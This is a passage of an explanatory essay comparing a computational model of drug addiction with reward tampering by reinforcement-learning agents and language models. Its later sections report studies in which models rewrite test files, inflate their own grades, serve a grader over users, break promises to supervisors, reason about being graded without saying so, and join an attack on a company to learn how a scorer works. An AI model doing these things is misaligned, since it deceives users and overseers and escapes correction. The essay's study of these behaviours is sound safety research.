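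### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), built a model of addiction on this difference. Cocaine and some other drugs increase dopamine chemically, so he assumed that every dose produces a positive error even when the user fully expected it. If each move takes one step and the next reward counts in full, his altered TD error is

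δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

where D is the drug's own dopamine surge. For natural rewards, Redish uses the ordinary TD error.

The maximum keeps the error at D or above, so every dose raises the drug's value by at least αD and the value grows without limit. If D were only added to the error, the value would stop rising once it exceeded the true return by D, because the error would then be zero.

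The table uses a reward of 1 and a surge of 0.025, both from Redish's simulations. It also assumes a step size of 0.1, a starting value of 0 and nothing of value after the dose.

| Doses or rewards so far | Natural reward | Drug, with D added but no minimum | Drug, Redish's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.162 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 2.162 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 3.412 |

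For the first few dozen doses, the drug looks like any other reward. After that, its learned value rises by 0.0025 with every dose. After 436 doses, that value passes the value of a natural reward worth 2, although the drug's own reward is still 1.

Redish's simulated agents were more likely to choose the drug the more often they had taken it, and less likely if the alternative reward was large. As the cost rose, their drug choices fell about half as steeply as their choices of natural rewards. Redish thinks it "highly unlikely" that real values grow without limit, because the body compensates for repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulations behaved similarly.

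Redish's model describes a different failure from the robot's. The drug user's value estimate ends up far too high, whereas the robot's critic ends up correct because endless pressing really is worth 100. To reproduce Redish's model, an artificial agent would have to interfere with the calculation of the prediction error δ instead of writing to its reward memory. Addiction of this kind is therefore only an analogy for the critic's convergence, which doesn't require false prediction errors.

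### Tests of Redish's model

Redish predicted that experienced drug users would show two surges of dopamine, one in response to the drug cue and another in response to the drug itself. Researchers have since recorded both in rats, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Results in people are less clear, according to *Disordered gambling*.

His second prediction, that more of the drug always means more value, was less successful. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, rats learned to press two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the doses from the other. On Redish's model, the remaining lever should have gained value, since every dose adds to it. Redish acknowledges that the results didn't fit this prediction.

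The third prediction was that blocking would not occur with drugs. If a dose always produces a positive prediction error, the animal should learn to value a new cue even when an old one already predicts the drug. Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found ordinary blocking.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) tested nicotine instead of cocaine in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*. They argued that nicotine makes dopamine neurons fire in bursts, as a prediction error does, whereas cocaine slows the removal of dopamine and inhibits the neurons' firing. They gave rats either food or nicotine as a reward. For ten days, some rats received a cue together with the reward and others received the two separately. For four more days, every rat received the reward with a second cue. The rats could then press a lever that turned on the second cue for five seconds.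 The table shows that lever's average share of all presses, where 50% means no preference.

| Reward | First cue already predicted the reward | First cue did not predict the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 59% | 69% |
| Nicotine | 57% | 55% |

The food results show blocking and the nicotine results don't, but the difference between the two patterns was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Neither nicotine group pressed significantly more than 50%. The nicotine results therefore provide little evidence about blocking, because the rats learned little about the second cue even when nothing blocked it.

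The seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue also pressed for the second one, at 74%. In his 2021 chapter, Redish treats this group as confirming his model in the animals most prone to overvalue the drug. But the group is small, and the same lever was active in both tests, so some rats may have preferred that lever. The rats that responded most to the food cue showed no such carry-over, which counts against this explanation.

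The model also mispredicts the effect of punishment. If each dose comes with an electric shock, so that r is −5, the error is still at least D and the drug still gains value. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* criticises earlier models for predicting that punishment has no effect even on new users. In animals, indifference to punishment develops only after long use. The paper proposes that a high-level evaluation controls early choices and quickly turns negative after punishment, while a low-level preference for the drug builds up slowly and later dominates. The paper's model also allows for blocking.

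These results count against Redish's original equation, but researchers still take the general idea seriously. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* still describes persistent prediction errors as a leading explanation of why drug cues trigger craving. This idea can't fully explain addiction, since people also become addicted to gambling, which involves no drug. Redish now regards addiction as a symptom with several possible causes, including false beliefs about a drug and an excessive preference for immediate reward.

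### Cocaine against sweet water and company

Experience with a drug doesn't always make its value overwhelming. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and nearly all preferred the saccharin. Larger doses of cocaine didn't reverse the preference, and it persisted in rats with escalated cocaine intake, a hallmark of addiction. Several rats strongly preferred the cocaine lever at first but later switched to saccharin.

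*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes an attempt to measure how much rats value cocaine relative to sweet water. The researchers required two lever presses for cocaine and gradually raised the number required for sweet water, to as many as 16 times that, until each of 11 rats chose the two equally often. They concluded that most rats value cocaine less than sweet water.

Measures of effort, by contrast, suggest that rats value cocaine more than saccharin. In one common test, the first dose takes one lever press, the second two, the third four and so on, so the eleventh takes 1,024. Rats will press more for cocaine than for saccharin in this test. Cocaine is a stimulant and may simply make rats press more, but Redish thinks this test engages a different system from the one used to choose between two levers. Repeated pressing probably depends on habit, and choosing between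 levers on planning. *Sugar addiction* also concludes that animals seem less motivated by sucrose than by cocaine or heroin.

Redish's explanation, if correct, is mildly encouraging for the argument from current values, because it means a planner can try a powerful artificial reward and still rank it below an ordinary one. But cocaine may simply be worth less to most rats than sweet water, in which case a fully converged critic would also rank the sweet water higher. The robot has no comparable reason to go back to the trash, because its button is worth 81 and cleaning is worth 10.

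Social contact can also compete with cocaine. *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction* describes mice that had learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine. After four 15-minute sessions with another mouse in a cocaine-free place, they lost this preference and didn't regain it when they next received cocaine. Four more cocaine sessions brought it back. The mice's preferences thus followed their recent experience, much as a critic's estimates would.

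Some animals are less resilient. Redish describes a minority of rats that choose cocaine over saccharin and will also cross an electrified floor to get it. Most rats take less cocaine as it becomes harder to get, but a small proportion, similar to the proportion of people who become addicted to drugs, will do almost anything for it. He considers the evidence for such a vulnerable minority overwhelming. Drug use is therefore different from addiction, and one rewarding experience doesn't determine what an animal or a person will want afterwards.

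### Why reading about cocaine changes so little

Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet he feels almost nothing either way when he imagines taking it. In his account, the brain's learned predictors change a lot after intense feelings but hardly at all after hearsay or neuroscience papers, so people get addicted after using cocaine and not after reading about it.

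A participant in the forum thread *AGI and Wireheading* suggests how this might work. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, memorise which patterns of activity in the cortex have preceded reward. Before someone first wireheads, the thought "I am going to wirehead now" has never preceded reward. The more general thought "I am going to feel really good" has, so knowing about wireheading creates a weak desire to try it, which concern for one's family can easily outweigh. After one experience, the specific thought has preceded reward too, and the participant expects addiction to follow.

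This account's claim that the pull is weak before exposure is more plausible than its claim that the pull is stronger afterwards. Most people who try a drug don't become addicted, and the mice needed several sessions before their preference changed. Both claims can still hold if the size of the change varies between individuals.

Someone who feels neutral about a drug may still take it. Everyone who is addicted to cocaine once chose, or at least agreed, to take it before knowing what it felt like. Redish gives the example of a teenager who starts smoking because he wrongly thinks it will make him attractive to girls. He doesn't need an appetite for nicotine to try it, because another desire is enough. The robot could also press its button for another reason, for instance if it believed that the button opened a cupboard full of trash.

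People who refuse addictive drugs often have reasons beyond a learned critic's low estimate of the drug's value. Like Hibbard with methamphetamine, they foresee what addiction would do to them, which the robot with MuZero's design can't do. Their refusals support Turner's account of a far-sighted agent better than they support the claim that any planner with a learned critic will avoid tampering with its reward.

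### What carries over to artificial agents

One commenter on Byrnes's work doubts that people's refusal to wirehead reveals anything about reinforcement learning. The commenter argues that evolution shaped people to care about real events and avoid wireheading. Their example is a mathematician who would turn down a drug that made them feel they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. In the commenter's view, an agent that learned only from its own rewards would lack this protection.

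Byrnes replies that people have innate drives to satisfy curiosity and win admiration, and that a false memory of a proof would satisfy neither. He expects the same mathematician to accept a pill that led to a real discovery on another problem and real admiration for it. On this account, refusing the false memory is compatible with ordinary reinforcement learning. This answers the objection in principle, but it also makes the human evidence harder to apply to the robot, because the mathematician's reward function includes many evolved drives while the robot's consists of a number in memory.

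Brains also limit artificial rewards, whereas the robot gets the same reward from every press. Rats often take cocaine as though they were topping it up to a fixed level, and repeated doses can lose some of their effect.

The gap between knowing that an action brings reward and wanting to take it may also depend on how brains learn. Designers could train a reward model on written descriptions of what earns reward, so that reading the hardware manual raised its predicted reward for pressing the button from 0 to 10. The robot could then prefer the button before touching it. Leo Gao attributes people's reluctance to wirehead partly to the simplicity of the brain's reward circuitry, which doesn't respond to an electrode until the current flows. Engineers could instead build a learner like the circuitry imagined in one reply to his essay, which could plan a little and steer a person towards addictive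 things they hadn't yet discovered.

Addicted people often say they want to stop, and many make plans to do so. Redish explains this by competition between several decision systems and by the way people discount the future, which lets someone want a cigarette now but want not to smoke next week. The robot has a constant discount factor and only one critic, so once that critic gave the button the highest value, no second system would counteract it.

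Individual differences could disappear as well. Most rats and people can try a drug and return to other things, and only a minority are vulnerable. But if a thousand robots share one critic, and one of them presses the button often enough to change that critic, all the others will favor pressing it too.

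## Whether the argument applies to language models

The robot chooses among imagined plans, but a language model normally doesn't. It reads a prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that its network computes. In reinforcement learning terms, the network is a policy. Most language models in use have no critic, so Premise 1, that the agent carries out the plan its critic scores highest, is false for them. What a model has learned from past reward still matters, because a policy learns from reward too.

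### Training with and without a critic

PPO uses its critic only in training, so developers normally set the critic aside afterwards and release only the policy.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without a critic even in training. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

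A positive advantage makes that answer's tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at a programming task that is too hard for it. Seven fail the tests and earn 0. The eighth changes the tests so that they pass, and earns 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward (0.125) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.33), so the tampering attempt gets an advantage of 2.6 and each honest failure gets −0.4. In the robot example, it took 14 presses before the critic's estimate alone could send the robot to the button. GRPO has no critic whose estimate must rise first, so the first rewarded tampering already makes tampering more likely, although one update may not change the model's behaviour much.

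If all eight attempts had earned a reward of 1, some honestly and some by tampering, every advantage would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from them. Training therefore reinforces tampering most on tasks where honest attempts usually fail.

The convergence objection has a counterpart for models without a critic. Turner's original argument also applies more directly to language models than to planners, because he limited it to policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO.

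### Value estimates inside the model

Some systems do put a language model inside a search. In the simplest kind, the model writes several answers and the system returns the one a learned reward model scores highest. Premise 1 is then true of the whole system, though not of the language model on its own.

A language model might also contain something like a critic that nobody deliberately trained. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for one with probes, small networks that read a model's internal activations. They used TD learning to train a probe to predict whether the model would answer a problem correctly, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The probe worked about as well when it could read fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer, and Xu and colleagues call this set "value neurons".

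Before the model had written anything, the probe scored only 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting from the length of the question alone scored 0.62. By the end of the answer, the probe mostly scored above 0.8.

Xu and colleagues then switched off the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

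| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC (science reasoning) | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2 | 24.2 |

Switching off randomly chosen neurons hardly affected the mathematics score. But Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons whose activations are unusually large. Switching those off could damage reasoning even if they had nothing to do with value.

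A probe also shows only that researchers can decode a forecast of success from the activations, not that the model uses that forecast to choose its words. And because every correct answer earned a reward of 1, the experiment can't distinguish a forecast of correctness from a forecast of reward. The same problem arose with the robot, whose critic could have been forecasting either trash or the number in the robot's reward memory.

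The researchers trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of an answer changed the model's chance of success, which is a kind of TD error. At the end of each paragraph, the model drafted four continuations, and the search kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the search picked a continuation at random. This system satisfies premise 1, and its evaluator had learned only from whether answers were right. It doesn't test premise 3, because none of the continuations included a way to tamper with anything.

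A student project gives some reason to be cautious about such evaluators. In *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles with another method that needs no critic. A simple probe became better at recognising correct solutions during training, improving from 0.912 to 0.982 on the same scale. When they made the probe's score part of the reward, the model's performance collapsed. A probe that recognises correct ordinary answers well can evidently be a poor target for optimisation, as was the frozen reward model that the simulated ant exploited.

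### What pretraining changes

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, including research papers about reward, programs that grade other programs, and stories about people who cheat in exams. The model can therefore reason about its grader, the process that scores its outputs, from the start of reinforcement learning.

In a 2022 essay, Turner asked why an early agent would think about reward any more than about the blue walls of its room. In 2025 he added a note saying he hadn't understood that pretraining would make thoughts about reward possible so early. He now thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the reward, may well strengthen these thoughts, though he says evidence still has to settle the question.

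The concession weakens the case for premise 3. A robot that learned about trash long before it learned about its reward memory gave the memory no credit, because trash already predicted the reward. A pretrained model starts with concepts of both the task and the grader, so neither has a head start. It can also easily meet Byrnes's condition that a thought must come before the reward to earn much credit. A model that reasons in writing can guess what the tests will check, write its program to pass them, and only then receive its reward.

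Thoughts about what the user needs will often precede the same reward and share the credit for it. But where the grader makes predictable mistakes, thinking about the grader will earn more reward than thinking about the user. Similarly, the robot's memory became the better predictor once the robot could use it to identify which trash the faulty sensor would miss.

Pretraining could also make premise 3 false before any reinforcement. The commenter who imagined a value function initialised from GPT-3 guessed that it would give a high score to typing a command that promises wonderful feelings. The score would come from how people write about pleasure, even if the agent had never been rewarded for tampering. But pretraining text also contains warnings about addiction and reasons not to cheat, so a pretrained model could equally begin with some disapproval of tampering and enough foresight to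 act on it.

### Models that exploit their graders

Distinguishing three claims makes the experiments on language models easier to interpret. The first is that a model exploits its grader, earning a high score without doing the task. The second is that it represents the grader, so that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The third is that it pursues reward for its own sake.

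The evidence for exploitation is the most direct. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, two small models did a task and then graded their own work from 0 to 1. The grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the models still graded themselves but were rewarded for their true performance.

When Llama-3.1-8B summarised news articles and its own grade was the reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external grader, its accuracy was about 0.20. The self-assigned grades for summaries exceeded true performance by 0.92, compared with 0.55 when the grades didn't affect the reward, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The effect was smaller on clearer tasks, such as judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, where the models' grades were too high by only about 0.20. The other model, Mistral-7B,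 also inflated its grades on arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75.

A model can learn to produce higher numbers without a concept of reward. Higher numbers earned more reward, so training made them more likely. The training method compared each reward with a running average and used no critic. Premise 2 was also false almost from the start, because the models had no period of clean experience before they could set their own reward.

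*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to the robot's. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two much larger models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, regardless of how it passed them. Both models learned to change the test files. This is reward tampering in the strict sense, since the tests served as the reward function.

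Exploitation also occurs in models that developers did not train for it. METR, which evaluates advanced models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR was not training the model, so the model's tendency to cheat predated the tests.

Research on reward tampering by language models goes back at least to work by Denison and colleagues in 2024. Højmark and colleagues cite that work and a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues when they warn that a model focused on its grader might eventually try to seize the reward process. They also cite the 2025 study as evidence that training a model on overt exploits can make it misbehave in situations unlike its training.

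### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

Some of the evidence that models have a general idea of a grader, and have not just learned to change test files as a narrow trick, comes from their internal activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of which the model never puts into words. It also reports that awareness of the grader increases during training and is lower in deployment. According to Højmark and colleagues, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training.

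*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that pushing a model's activations towards that concept makes its behaviour worse. Pushing hard in the opposite direction made the model more likely to write warm conversational prose and less likely to commit to an answer. On 100 programming tasks, the direction made no significant difference to performance.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader change its behaviour. This is difficult to test because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader act alike whenever the users and the grader want the same thing. Stating in the prompt that their preferences differ may not help, since a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style the users preferred.

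The researchers instead planted the beliefs through further training. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. The other set reverses the preferences. The documents describe what each party wants and never how a model behaves. If the model follows its grader, the two copies should write different code. The researchers measured this with

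gap = logit(p₁) − logit(p₂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p₁ is how often the model uses single quotation marks when it believes the grader wants them, and p₂ is how often it uses them when it believes the users want them. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference more than the users'. An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference, and it failed because models inferred that the other parties shared it.

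Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training in all three comparisons. The gaps between the other three changed much less, which is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at learning from the documents.

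Another experiment used documents about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after training on each set of documents.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
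|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In both columns, the documents say that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. The late checkpoint was therefore honest mostly when it believed honesty would score well, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished.

Reading about cocaine hasn't made Byrnes want it, and the robot's reward model might likewise not change when the robot reads its hardware manual. The late checkpoint, by contrast, changed its behaviour after training on descriptions of what a grader rewards, although it received no reward for the change. The change came from documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. After training on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, the checkpoint broke its promise about as often as before.

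Following a grader's preferences is different from tampering with the grader, but results from the two Redwood Research models link these behaviours to some extent. On short programming tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's choice between two ways of writing a list by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the version that had learned to change test files. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. None of the documents mentioned changing tests, so learning to exploit one grader seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

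*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* provides evidence for the same conclusion. During reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, its model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions.

The trend that Højmark and colleagues report comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. They also checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It correctly identified the models that favoured the grader or OpenAI's leadership, but the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of the four sets. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, which had started out leaning towards the grader.

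### Whether models pursue reward for its own sake

None of these studies shows that a language model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on beliefs about what the grader rewards. OpenAI uses the same definition and says it applies whether a model values the grader's approval in itself or seeks it to protect some other aim.

The second possibility reverses Turner's argument about foresight. A language model in training may foresee that a low score would change its values, and try to earn high scores to prevent that. Turner's far-sighted agent avoids the reward button for the same reason, to protect its values. Both agents judge the future by their present aims, as premise 4 requires, so premise 4 doesn't determine whether an agent will seek reward or avoid it.

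Either kind of reward-seeker is hard to correct through training. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets the same score as one that aims to do the task well, so training doesn't favour the second. If developers penalise some bad behaviour, the model may learn only that this grader gives it a low score.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and their motive is also unclear. METR and Redwood Research investigated. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. This is strong evidence that they represented the scorer and meant to exploit it. But an agent could want a passing score because it valued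 the score, because it took passing to be its assignment, or because training had made it persist with whatever earned a pass.

Under Turner's definition, a reward optimizer must reliably prefer reward over the completed task, but it need not desire reward. One o3 transcript fits this description. The user asked for an odd number, information attached to the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model satisfied the grader instead of the user. However, Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity. On tests they designed to elicit such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, which is frequent but hardly reliable.

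A better test of motive would be to convince a model that the grader's verdict could no longer affect it or anything it cared about. A model that sought approval to protect another aim would then have no reason to keep seeking it. If it did keep seeking approval, it might value approval for its own sake or just be acting out of habit from reinforcement learning.
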